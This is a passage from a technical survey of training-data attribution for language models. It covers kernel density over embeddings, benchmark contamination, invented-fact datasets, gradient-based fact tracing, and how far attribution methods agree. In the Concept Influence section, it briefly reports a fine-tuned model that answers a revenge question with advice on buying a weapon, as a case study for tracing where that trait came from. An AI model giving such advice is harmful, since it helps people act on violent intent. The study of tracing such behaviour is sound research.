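Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure distance in meaning with an embedding model, a neural network that turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The vectors have length one, so the distance between two texts runs from 0 for identical texts to 2 for opposite vectors. Vectors at right angles, as one might expect for unrelated texts, are about 1.41 apart.

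The kernel density estimate for a query *q* is an average over all *n* texts in the corpus:

KDE(*q*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *K*(*xᵢ*, *q*).

The kernel *K* is a function that gives nearby texts a high value and distant texts a low one. With a Gaussian kernel, a text at distance *d* gets exp(−*d*²/2*h*²), which is 1 for an exact copy and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The bandwidth *h* sets how quickly it falls. For a corpus of three texts, at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 from the query, the calculation looks like this:

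| Distance from the query | Kernel value, *h* = 0.5 | Kernel value, *h* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.923 | 0.135 |
| 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.000004 |
| 1.0 | 0.135 | practically 0 |
| Density (the average) | 0.555 | 0.045 |

Adding an exact copy of the query to this corpus raises the density by a fifth, to 0.666, with the wide bandwidth. With the narrow one, the density rises to 0.284, more than six times its original value. A narrow bandwidth is therefore better at detecting copies, while a wide one also counts text that is only loosely related.

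Summing over every text is practical for a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples but not for billions. For those, Kirchenbauer and colleagues adapted a shortcut called DEANN. They find the *k* nearest texts to the query and compute the average kernel value of those exactly. For everything else, they draw a random sample and use its average. The combined estimate weights the two averages by the number of texts they stand for:

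density ≈ (*k*/*n*) × (average over the nearest) + ((*n* − *k*)/*n*) × (average over the random sample).

### Leaking test questions into fine-tuning data

The controlled experiment used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Kirchenbauer and colleagues picked 1,000 of its 14,042 test questions at random and had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase each one three times, including the answer choices. They then added zero to three paraphrases of each question, with or without an exact copy, to MMLU's 99,842 training questions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for two passes on each of the possible mixtures.

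To put the mixtures on one scale, they defined "effective epochs", where an epoch is one pass over the training data. They multiplied each leaked version's cosine similarity to the original question (1 for an exact copy) by the number of passes, then summed the results. Over two passes, an exact copy contributes 2 effective epochs and a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.9 contributes 1.8, for a total of 3.8.

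Accuracy on the leaked questions rose with effective epochs, and it also rose with density. Density is the more interesting predictor because computing it requires neither the correct answers nor any output from the model. Regressions that allowed for differences between subjects, questions and question lengths linked higher density to higher accuracy and to lower perplexity. (Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so an average loss of 2 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4.)

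According to the regression coefficients, an exact copy multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.9, and three paraphrases together multiplied them by about 1.8. In a training set of roughly 100,000 texts, one exact copy adds about 0.00001 to the density. According to the density regression, an increase of that size should multiply the odds by about 1.8, close to the effect of planting a copy. This match is less impressive than it sounds, because the planted copies made density vary so much.

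The p-value for accuracy deserves little weight because, after conversion to the same units, the standard error for density is about two thousand times smaller than the one for exact copies. The density values are so small that they probably caused a numerical problem. The perplexity regression shows no such anomaly. It predicts that one copy lowers perplexity by 0.22, and planting one copy actually lowered it by 0.16.

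Neither scale handles paraphrases well. If three paraphrases each have a similarity of 0.9 to the original, effective epochs count them as 2.7 exact copies. Each lies 0.45 from the original, so in a density estimate with a bandwidth of 0.1 its kernel value is 0.00005, which adds almost nothing. The regressions put three paraphrases at slightly less than one exact copy. A bandwidth of about 0.3 would give that result for this similarity, but nobody could have known that before running the experiment.

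Kirchenbauer and colleagues also trained the model on only the test questions, and found that it needed more than 30 passes to approach a perfect score. They conclude that contamination alone is no reason to dismiss the benchmark results of models of this size. That seems right for a few stray copies, but how far it extends depends on the number of copies and the size of the corpus. *Hubble* (2025) provides pairs of models with up to 8 billion weights, pretrained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. In each pair, one model's training data also included deliberately inserted book passages, biographies and test sets. The risk of memorization depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus. Density also depends on this relative frequency, because ten copies add 10/*n* in a corpus of *n* texts, and a fifth as much in a corpus five times as large.

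Planting a copy of a test question is an extreme intervention. Most people who want attribution care about ordinary training text, where the evidence from fine-tuning is much weaker. In a second experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues left out all training questions in one broad subject area at a time, using four areas with 2,000 to 4,000 questions each. Density around the corresponding test questions fell as expected, but accuracy changed only slightly and inconsistently, and leaving out the math questions had a surprisingly large effect on biology. The researchers call these results inconclusive.

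### Density in a pretraining corpus

For pretraining, Kirchenbauer and colleagues studied Pythia 6.9B and its training data, a deduplicated version of the Pile. They split its 134 million documents into about 3.5 billion 50-word segments, each overlapping the next by ten words. For each query, they used the 1,000 nearest segments and a random sample of 10,000 others, and set the bandwidth to 0.5.

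Kirchenbauer and colleagues used three sets of queries: 10,000 random segments of the Pile, the MMLU test questions, and 10,000 questions from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers. Only the Pile segments came from the model's training corpus. When a question had a reference answer, they measured the perplexity of both the question and the answer. They also replaced the nearest-neighbor density with a simpler measure, the average distance to the nearest neighbors.

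| Text whose perplexity they measured | Does higher density among the nearest neighbors go with lower perplexity? | Does a shorter average distance go with lower perplexity? |
|---|---|---|
| Pile segments | Yes (p < .001) | Yes (p < .001) |
| MMLU questions | No effect (p = .95) | Yes (p < .001) |
| MMLU correct answers | Yes, slightly (p = .001) | Yes (p = .002) |
| OpenOrca questions | Yes (p < .001) | Yes (p = .001) |
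| OpenOrca answers | No effect | No effect |

The clearest result is for the Pile segments, where a nearest-neighbor density higher by 0.1 was associated with a perplexity lower by about 6. The MMLU results are harder to interpret. Perplexity had no detectable relation to neighborhood density but was related to the average distance to neighbors. Both measures summarize closeness to training text, so the conclusion depends on which one is used.

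In the random sample, Pile segments that were closer to the randomly chosen text had slightly higher perplexity, the opposite of the nearest-neighbor result. Kirchenbauer and colleagues were surprised, and suggest that intuition is a poor guide to distances in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. A text that is fairly close to a random collection of texts may not be especially close to any one text.

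The random sample almost completely determines the combined estimate, because the 1,000 neighbors have a weight of 1,000 divided by 3.5 billion, or about 0.0000003. Suppose all 1,000 are exact copies of the query, each with a kernel value of 1, and every other segment is unrelated to it, at a distance of 1.41. With a bandwidth of 0.5, each unrelated segment has a kernel value of 0.0183. The combined density is then 0.0183159, compared with 0.0183156 without any copies. The sampling error in the random part would hide this difference.

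An exact sum over all 3.5 billion segments would give the same answer, so the approximation is not the cause. A kernel density estimate averages over the whole corpus, and in a corpus this large the small contributions of unrelated text add up to far more than those of the neighbors. With a bandwidth of 0.1, an unrelated segment would contribute about 10⁻⁴⁴ and the copies would dominate, but the estimate would then miss anything much looser than a near-copy. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore analyzed the nearest neighbors separately. This solves the problem but again relies on a small set of texts chosen in advance as the relevant ones.

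### Density and cause

Density and perplexity could be correlated without one causing the other. A cookie notice has thousands of near-copies on the web, so its density is high. It is also formulaic, so a model trained on a different web corpus would predict it easily too. Separating the effect of the neighbors from the easiness of the text requires comparing models trained with and without those neighbors. The leak experiment includes that comparison but the pretraining experiment doesn't, so the pretraining result for the Pile is a correlation.

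Density also doesn't depend on how training went. A query has the same density for every model trained on a given corpus, whatever their sizes, seeds or data orders. A page counts equally whether the model saw it in the first batch or the last, and would still count equally if later training erased everything it contributed. Density therefore describes the support available in the corpus, not whether a particular model used it. *DataDignity* (2026), which uses fabricated articles to test the retrieval of source documents, similarly warns that a high rank in its own results is evidence that a document supports an answer but doesn't establish that the document caused it.

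Similarity to the training data does not even predict performance consistently. In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) compared two large pretraining datasets, the Pile and C4, with standard benchmarks. They first tested a case where similarity should matter. Pythia 6.9B had to tell whether a forum post came from a board about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science, and they translated posts into other languages to make them less like the mostly English training data. The model did worse as the share of translated text grew.

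The relationship disappeared across the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench Lite, where none of Yauney and colleagues' similarity measures correlated significantly with the scores of three models. Within a task, questions the models got right were no closer to their nearest training document than questions they got wrong. The similarity measures mostly did not correlate with each other either. To show that similar text can still be hard, Yauney and colleagues kept the forum posts but changed the question to whether each was written before or after noon. The text was as similar to the training data as before, but accuracy was no better than chance.

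Kirchenbauer and colleagues say they haven't disproved the similarity hypothesis. With fewer than twenty tasks and a strict correction for multiple tests, only a correlation above about 0.7 in magnitude would have been significant. One measure reached −0.67 for one of the models, in the direction the hypothesis predicts. The comparison of individual questions doesn't depend on the number of tasks, so it is stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

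Kirchenbauer and colleagues, whose work overlapped with this study, reply that density can explain much of the variation if it is measured the right way. The two sets of findings conflict less than either paper suggests. Yauney and colleagues mostly looked at whether a model answers correctly. In the pretraining experiment in *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues got their strongest result for how well the model predicts a passage it has trained on, and their results for questions and answers from elsewhere were inconsistent. Density reliably correlated with accuracy only where they had added the test questions to the training data. A reasonable reading is that nearby training text makes wording familiar, but familiar wording often isn't what makes a question easy.

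### Three choices behind every density estimate

The embedding model determines which texts count as close. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used small, fast models built for search, partly because embedding billions of segments with a large model would take too much compute. As a check, they searched for the ten nearest neighbors of each leaked question and recovered more than 92% of the planted copies and paraphrases. In small tests with the fine-tuned models, features taken from Llama 2 itself did no better. Finding paraphrases is a fairly easy test, though. Two sentences that give different dates for the opening of the same bridge will usually be very close together even though only one supports the right answer.

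*Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tested embeddings on something closer to what a language model learns, namely whether training texts that lie close together in an embedding space also have similar losses during pretraining. It used a model with 1.7 billion weights. All the embeddings it tried were useful for choosing pretraining data, and averaging the vectors of a text's tokens was surprisingly competitive with more sophisticated embeddings. So a small embedding model may do little harm. The result also suggests that models built for search were not designed to capture the kind of similarity that matters here.

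The length of the segments also matters. If the whole corpus were one segment, every query would have a single neighbor, and if each word were a segment, density would just be word frequency. Kirchenbauer and colleagues chose 50 words because that is about as long as a short paragraph. They think their shorter segments may explain why they found more than Yauney and colleagues, who embedded whole documents, but they didn't test other lengths.

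The bandwidth is also a free choice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues selected theirs by trying a range of values on the leaked questions, where they knew the locations of the copies. Someone investigating a real corpus wouldn't have that information, and the calculation with 3.5 billion segments shows that the bandwidth can determine whether the neighbors affect the density estimate at all.

### Invented events

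A real corpus can state one fact in hundreds of ways, which makes it very hard to count how often a model was trained on that fact. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing the facts. The dataset is a tool for studying memorization rather than an attribution method. ML Anthology's July 2026 publication list, *Kirchenbauer, John*, shows no newer work on training data, including attribution, but the list is incomplete and omits *LMD3*.

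Kirchenbauer and colleagues used GPT-4o to write premises for 100 fictional events, such as the discovery of a "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon. GPT-4o expanded each premise into a fact sheet of people, places, dates and reasons, then turned each sheet into 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. The resulting 1,500 documents had five questions each, or 7,500 in total. Kirchenbauer and colleagues removed duplicates and any question that GPT-4o could answer without seeing the document, which left 3,036. They made these multiple-choice by borrowing wrong answers from other questions.

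They then continued training existing Llama and Gemma models on batches that were 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. With half or all of each batch made up of fiction, the models simply memorized the documents. The experiments differed in what they held out:

| Split | Training text | Held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Event | All documents about two thirds of the events | All documents about the other third |
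| Document | Most of the documents about every event | One document per style for every event |
| Style | Four styles for every event | The remaining style, either news or blogs |
| Fictsheets | Fact sheets for two thirds of the events | Fact sheets for the other third |

### What the models learned from each split

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested for verbatim memorization by giving a model the beginning of a document and checking whether it reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly. With the Document split, the models learned to do this for the training documents after enough repetition, but almost never for held-out documents about the same events. The ability to recite a text therefore came from training on that text.

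Loss on the held-out documents fell at first, as the models picked up facts and style that the documents shared, then rose as the models overfitted. Larger models learned faster. The lowest held-out loss was somewhat lower with the Document split than with the Event split, as one would expect if knowing an event helps a model predict another account of it. But the difference was small, and most of the improvement also appeared on documents about events the model had never encountered. How far an example's effect spreads to similar unseen text also matters when measuring how much of that effect survives forgetting.

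Training on the fact sheets helped least, even though a fact sheet lists the facts more plainly than a news article or blog post does. The models memorized the sheets almost at once, improved little or not at all on held-out sheets, and gained less on the questions than they did from the documents. Kirchenbauer and colleagues think that models learn a fact better from varied wording. But the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of repetition, because with only 66 training sheets, the models went through them many more times than through the much larger set of documents.

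The answers to the multiple-choice questions are the most instructive part for attribution. Training on the documents alone, without the questions, raised accuracy, and training on web text alone did not. It would be natural to credit the documents about an event for the model's better answers about that event. The Event split allows a check. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy changed as follows:

| Questions | Before training | After training | Gain |
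|---|---|---|---|
| About events in the training documents (1,984) | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| About events held out entirely (1,052) | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

The model improved almost as much on events it had never read about as on events it had. Seeing an event's own documents added perhaps half a point, but with this many questions the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points, so the true value could be zero or a few points. The fiction as a whole clearly caused the improvement, but for most of the questions the model learned to answer, it would be wrong to attribute the correct answer to the documents that state it.

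Flawed questions explain part of this. One held-out question asks who discovered the Waterfall Whisper phenomenon, and the choices are "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". Before training, the model ranked "tie" first. Afterwards it chose Thomas Bright, the only person on the list, which it could have done without knowing anything about the event. "Western and Eastern" was a choice in almost a third of the questions. The model had preferred that phrase before training in 26% of the newly correct answers about trained events and 30% of those about held-out events. When these cases are excluded, the model correctly answered after training 21% of the questions it had initially missed about trained events and 19% of those about held-out events, so the gap remains small.

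Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found that words and names shared between the two groups of questions didn't explain which held-out questions the model learned to answer. They conclude that the models learned mainly "distributionally, not atomically", that is, they learned general patterns of the fiction more than individual facts. The poor quality of the answer choices makes this hard to establish, because models that have learned general patterns will tend to do well on a test that rewards them. The researchers have since released a second set of multiple-choice questions with wrong answers written specifically for each one, but the published experiments use the older set.

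Kirchenbauer and colleagues leave open whether any of this holds in pretraining, where such documents might make up 0.0005% of the data instead of 5%. At that density, the models might need many more documents about each event to learn anything measurable from them.

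## Influential text and text that states the answer

A passage can state a fact without having much effect on a model, and a passage that never mentions the fact can make the model more likely to state it. Both cases are common in language models, and the distinction Worledge and colleagues drew between corroborative and contributive sources allows for both.

### The capital of Poland

Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of Poland is", and gives Warsaw a probability of 0.5, Kraków 0.4 and everything else 0.1. Training on enough newspaper datelines such as "Warsaw, 12 October" could make the model more likely to write "Warsaw" in any context. If they double the odds of Warsaw from 1:1 to 2:1, its probability rises to 0.67. "The capital of Germany is Berlin" could also raise it, by teaching the model that the name of a city comes next. Neither text says that Warsaw is the capital of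 Poland, so neither would satisfy a reader who wanted a source for the answer.

The sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" states the answer, but training on it has little effect on a model that already gives "Warsaw" a high probability. If *p* is the probability of the right token, the derivative of the loss −log *p* with respect to that token's raw score is *p* − 1. Its size is 0.5 when *p* is 0.5 but only 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, so the gradient on the weights is fifty times smaller. Researchers call this saturation. It affects any method that takes its gradients from the finished model, because the sentence that taught the model a fact may produce almost no gradient by the end of training.

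### Word matching against gradients

Fact tracing is the task of finding the training examples that taught a model to state a particular fact. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) proposed the task and introduced the first quantitative benchmark for it. The paper compared two attribution methods, TracIn and one based on the model's internal representations, with BM25, a standard search formula that needs no model. BM25 scores a text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight, so for a query about Warsaw and Poland, those two names determine most of the score.

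The benchmark used mT5, a language model that Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned on Wikipedia sentences with a name blanked out. They kept only facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. For each fact, the methods ranked every sentence that stated it among about 300 distractors, some of which had many of the same words or the same answer. The methods were scored by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence. If the first correct sentences for three facts are in positions 1, 2 and 4, the score is 0.58.

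BM25 scored 0.78, the representations 0.64, and TracIn 0.49 with checkpoints from fine-tuning. TracIn did better, at 0.62, with checkpoints from before fine-tuning, even though the model had not yet learned the facts. It also worked best with gradients from the layer that turns words into vectors, so even its successes may have come largely from matching words.

TracIn beat BM25 on invented facts, reversing the earlier result. Akyürek and colleagues created 5,000 entities, each with four interchangeable names such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and reworded the relations between them so that a query and its source shared few words. TracIn scored a perfect 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. Across queries, 99.5% of TracIn's ten highest-ranked sentences stated the fact, compared with 52% of BM25's.

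Both tests count a sentence as correct only if it states the fact. With real facts, this penalizes a method for finding indirect evidence. A model can learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that gives his birthplace as Honolulu, but the benchmark mostly counts such sentences as mistakes. Akyürek and colleagues designed the invented facts so that none could be inferred from anything else, so only the sentences stating a fact could have taught it. TracIn did well on these facts, but the invented data also had less overlap in wording and no saturation from pretraining, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

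### The tail-patch test

Chang and colleagues measured whether each passage states a fact and whether it influences the model. To identify passages that state the fact, they used annotations for Wikipedia sentences and a separate language model for web pages. They measured influence with a test they call a tail-patch, which they also used to evaluate the variants of TrackStar. Its score is the average rise in the probability of the correct answer after one more training step on each of the top ten passages.

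The table compares BM25 and Gecko, a text-embedding model, with TrackStar, the compressed-gradient method. The first two columns of results come from searching Wikipedia sentences, and the last two from searching the pretraining data.

| Passages | Wikipedia: a top-ten passage states the fact | Wikipedia: tail-patch score | Pretraining data: a top-ten passage states the fact | Pretraining data: tail-patch score |
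|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25's choices | 77% | +0.41% | 85% | +0.83% |
| Gecko's choices | 79% | +0.31% | 83% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar's choices | 50% | +0.90% | 52% | +2.11% |
| Sentences annotated as stating the fact | – | +0.52% | – | – |

BM25 and Gecko were much better at finding text that supports the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much. Even sentences that definitely state the fact (last row) raised it less than TrackStar's passages did, so better search for supporting text would not match TrackStar's effect.

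The tail-patch test is biased toward TrackStar over BM25. A gradient dot product predicts the result of one small training step, and the test applies such a step to the same weights that TrackStar uses. This advantage does not guarantee a good score, since plain dot products did badly on the pretraining data.

Many of the passages TrackStar chose were only partly related to the fact. For facts that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in the pretraining data, nearly 40% of its top passages stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched a name in the fact. Over all facts, 62% of the top passages contained some or all of the answer's name. Chang and colleagues suspect that such passages make that answer more probable in general, as the Warsaw datelines might. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different man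 called Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name.

Other passages supported the answer through a chain of reasoning. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, TrackStar's first result said he was born in Amsterdam, so a reader could guess that the answer was Dutch. A few results had no visible connection to the fact. The top passage for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit advertised a podcast about comics and video games.

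The passages TrackStar ranked highest stated the fact more often as models grew and as training went on. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that more capable models rely more on text that contains the fact. Their largest model had 8 billion weights and answered only about a third of the full set of questions correctly, so today's models may rely on such text considerably more.

### When the wording changes

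People who check facts or investigate copyright may want the supporting text and not care about tail-patch scores. Even for them, BM25 is less dependable than these results suggest, because the benchmark queries use the same names as the sources. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that BM25's precision and recall both fell sharply when an automatic paraphraser reworded the queries. TracIn was also influenced by surface form, and tended to retrieve sentences with the same missing word as the query.

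The benchmark in *DataDignity* deliberately makes it harder to find the source of an answer by matching wording. It has 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, with five short questions about each. Nine existing models with 1 to 8 billion weights trained on the articles and variants of them before answering the questions. Some variants keep the facts and change the wording. Others, called anti-documents, keep the subject, the style and much of the wording but delete or alter the facts needed for the answers. A method that relies on topic will rank an anti-document highly, which the benchmark counts as an error.

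The best of eleven text-search methods put a correct source in its top ten for 56% of plainly worded questions, 37% of questions surrounded by irrelevant text, and 12% of indirect questions. A ranking model trained on answers with known sources, with anti-documents among its wrong examples, reached 77%, 59% and 18% in the same three conditions. It needed thousands of answers with known sources for each language model, which nobody has for an ordinary pretraining corpus.

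Anti-documents are another example of text that may influence an answer without supporting it. Because the models also trained on the variants, an anti-document may have helped a model learn an invented person's name and the kind of article in which the name appears. The benchmark is right to reject the anti-document as a source, but that rejection doesn't show whether it influenced the model.

### Procedures behind reasoning

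There is often no reason to expect the training data to contain the answer to an arithmetic question. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC influence functions to compare the texts that influence reasoning with those that influence factual recall. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents by influence for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions asked for simple calculations, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or the solution of a linear equation.

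They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question's answer. They found the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the reasoning questions, they found two answers with the smaller model and none with the larger one. They counted an answer as found even if its steps were spread over separate documents, such as one containing 7 − 4 = 3 and another containing 3 × 7 = 21. The steps for at least 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions were in the sample, but in lower-ranked documents.

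The top documents for reasoning questions often described a method instead. For the slope questions, they included a JavaScript function that computes (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁) and a textbook exercise with the same formula. Documents that gave the procedure in code or mathematics appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Documents influential for one slope question tended to be influential for others with different numbers. Factual questions mostly lacked this pattern, as one would expect if each fact depends on its own texts.

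Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply procedures learned from many documents rather than look up stored answers. The main weakness is that they searched only 2.5 billion tokens of the pretraining data. If the models relied on rare documents with worked solutions, the search could easily have missed them. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and point out that the documents they did find are plainly relevant.

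Ruis and colleagues also measured influence on the whole written solution. Most of the words in a solution such as "First, let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses" describe the procedure, and only a few tokens are the answer. Documents with step-by-step working would rank highly for that reason alone. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the analysis on questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and they mostly found no correlation between those questions. They also acknowledge that some of the correlation between reasoning questions seems to come from how the steps are formatted.

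### Removing a property and looking for it

None of these experiments establishes which pretraining texts a model learned something from. Sindlinger and colleagues designed a study around that problem, which they published in November 2026. It has three steps:

1. Find every training sentence that contains a certain property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and split the corpus into sentences with and without it.
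2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another on the part without the property. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
3. Compute influence scores for those questions, and check whether the top-ranked sentences come from the part with the property.

The second step makes the test convincing. After it, if a high-ranking sentence lacks the property, we can't explain this by saying that the model learned the pattern elsewhere, at least not well enough to answer the question.

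Each question compares a right sentence with a wrong one that differs only in the property. Sindlinger and colleagues mainly ranked training sentences by their influence on the right sentence minus their influence on the wrong one. The subtraction cancels much of what the two sentences have in common. The table shows the share of the ten top-ranked training sentences that have the property, using the best result from gradient similarity, TrackStar or K-FAC for the models with the most training data. The last column compares BM25 with that result.

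| Property | Right and wrong sentence | Top-ten sentences with the property | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Lower |
| Question-word order | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | At most 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | At most 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
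| Facts, in mixed public-domain text | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | The same | 26% | Lower |

BM25's results depend heavily on the subtraction. "Himself" is the only word that distinguishes the right reflexive sentence from the wrong one, so BM25 finds sentences with "himself". For the fact about Paris, only "France" is left after the subtraction, so BM25 ranks any sentence about France highly. BM25 did much better on facts when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the right sentence alone, so its low score here does not contradict its success in Chang and colleagues' test.

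Outside an experiment, nobody has a matching wrong sentence to subtract. Ranking by the right sentence alone gave similar results for facts, question-word order and "there" with a quantifier, but it was not enough for reflexives and words that need a negative. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity consistently did worst.

The factual part of the study used 7,731 relations such as Warsaw–capital–Poland. Sindlinger and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right name above all the other candidates in three differently worded sentences. They tested only facts whose two names occurred together at least ten times in the corpus. To remove a fact, they deleted every sentence that contained both names. They also deleted sentences that contained only one of the names if that name had fewer than 30,000 mentions.

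Removing every sentence found to contain both names in a fact made surprisingly little difference. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points from 18.8% on the mixed text, and by 3.2 points from 20.5% on Wikipedia. On the 3,221 facts tested, the Wikipedia drop is a net loss of about 100. The model trained on everything got 261 facts right that the filtered model got wrong, so the filtered model must have gained about 160 others. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that removing sentences about Warsaw also makes the model less likely to give Warsaw as the answer for other countries, so it can correctly answer Prague for the Czech Republic. Of the 660 Wikipedia facts that the full model got right, the filtered model still got about 400 right. It may have guessed some of them from the form of a name, and the search for names will have missed some sentences.

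The influence scores were tested only on the facts that did not survive. For the Wikipedia model with K-FAC, 66% of the top-ten sentences named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. About a fifth had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

The low precision for facts is partly due to how a hit was defined. A sentence counted as a hit only if it named both entities, but for less common names, the deleted text also included sentences that named only one. Some of the sentences counted as misses were therefore part of the text whose combined removal made the model forget the fact.

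The verbless sentences look more like a side effect of the method. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled every gradient to length one, which favors short texts. Suppose each token contributes a gradient of the same size, all at right angles to each other, and only one token is relevant to the query. The cosine between the text's gradient and the relevant token's gradient is then 1/√*n* for a text of *n* tokens. It is 0.5 for four tokens and 0.2 for twenty-five, although the relevant token contributes the same amount to the weight update in both texts.

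The models were small, each was trained with a single seed, and the scores covered a sample of about 5 million sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues also did not examine when in training the models saw the relevant examples. They leave that to future work, including whether influence functions are worse at finding early examples than late ones.

### How far the methods agree

The choice of attribution method would matter less if different methods ranked the same texts highly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared twelve methods on seven language models, each fine-tuned on five datasets. Four methods used gradients, three used the model's internal states, two used external embedding models and three used word overlap. Methods that used the same source of information agreed moderately on how to rank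 1,000 training documents, but those that used different sources agreed little. The correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings was negligible. These results were much the same across models.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Random guessing gets 50% right. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods that used the same source of information. Between methods that used different sources, it exceeded 65% only for word overlap and embeddings.

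Some pairs of methods had high predictability even though their rankings barely correlated, notably plain gradient similarity and influence functions with a Hessian. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this to mean that the methods agree on the relative importance of individual documents but not on the full ranking. That interpretation is hard to accept, because a full ranking consists of comparisons between pairs of documents. If two methods order 80% of random pairs the same way, their Kendall correlation is the share of pairs ordered the same way minus the share ordered differently, or 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

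A likelier explanation is that the test fits a separate weight for each query and allows that weight to be negative, so a method that produces exactly the reverse ranking also counts as a perfect predictor. If the rankings agree for some queries and are reversed for others, predictability will be high while the average correlation is close to zero. A reversed ranking would mislead someone who wants to know which texts helped, because it puts the least helpful texts first.

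### Errors and discoveries

A text that looks irrelevant may top an influence ranking because the method failed, or because the text influenced the model in an unexpected way. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations for grammar. They ranked the sentences of a Wikipedia corpus by their influence on 15 grammatical patterns and set aside every sentence that their filters recognized as containing the pattern. They then retrained small language models without the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences.

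For all 15 patterns and all five starting seeds, accuracy fell further than it did after removing the same number of random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less, as did removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern itself, for the five patterns common enough to allow the comparison. Removing the sentences chosen for one pattern typically lowered accuracy on another by only 0.3 points.

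The sentences that looked irrelevant had therefore mattered, at least as a group. Many of them shared part of the pattern's structure. Sindlinger and colleagues noticed something similar in their rankings, where "the boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself". But a group of 60,000 sentences can have a large effect even if many of them have none, so the result doesn't show that every surprising sentence in a top-ten list is influential.

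The evidence is weaker for facts. A sentence that names only Warsaw might well make "Warsaw" a more likely answer, and the tail-patch scores fit this. But Sindlinger and colleagues made a single filtered corpus by deleting both the sentences with one name and those with both names, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Sometimes the method explains parts of a model's answer that the researcher did not mean to ask about. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model that answers a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon. The researcher wants to know where the malice came from, but the answer also mentions identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. A standard influence function explains the loss on every token of the answer, and the themes it brought out included legal terms, tax relief and restaurants.

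Kowal and colleagues therefore replace the query's loss with the strength of a concept. They find a direction **v** in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", and use the gradient of **v** · *a*, where *a* is the activity at one layer while the model processes the query. They leave the rest of the influence formula unchanged. For the revenge question, the leading themes became slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and they came almost entirely from the harmful half of the fine-tuning data. Retraining without the examples that the concept version ranked highest also removed the trait more effectively than retraining without those that standard influence functions ranked highest.

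This works only for behavior that a single direction captures well. A trait like malice may have such a direction, but a user would need a separate direction for each fact. The concept scores correlated only moderately with the standard ones, at 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets and lower on the fourth, so changing what the query measures can alter the ranking as much as changing the method does.

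Inspecting the top-ranked passages cannot show which relevant passages the ranking missed. Chang and colleagues found that the share of top passages that stated the fact or matched its names dropped for facts that occurred 10,000 or more times in the pretraining data, even though these facts had the most supporting text. Part of the drop came from badly formed questions, such as one about a place called "City". Chang and colleagues suggest that saturation may explain some of the rest, because the model learns these facts early and their gradients have shrunk by the final checkpoint.

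## Testing influence estimates by changing the data

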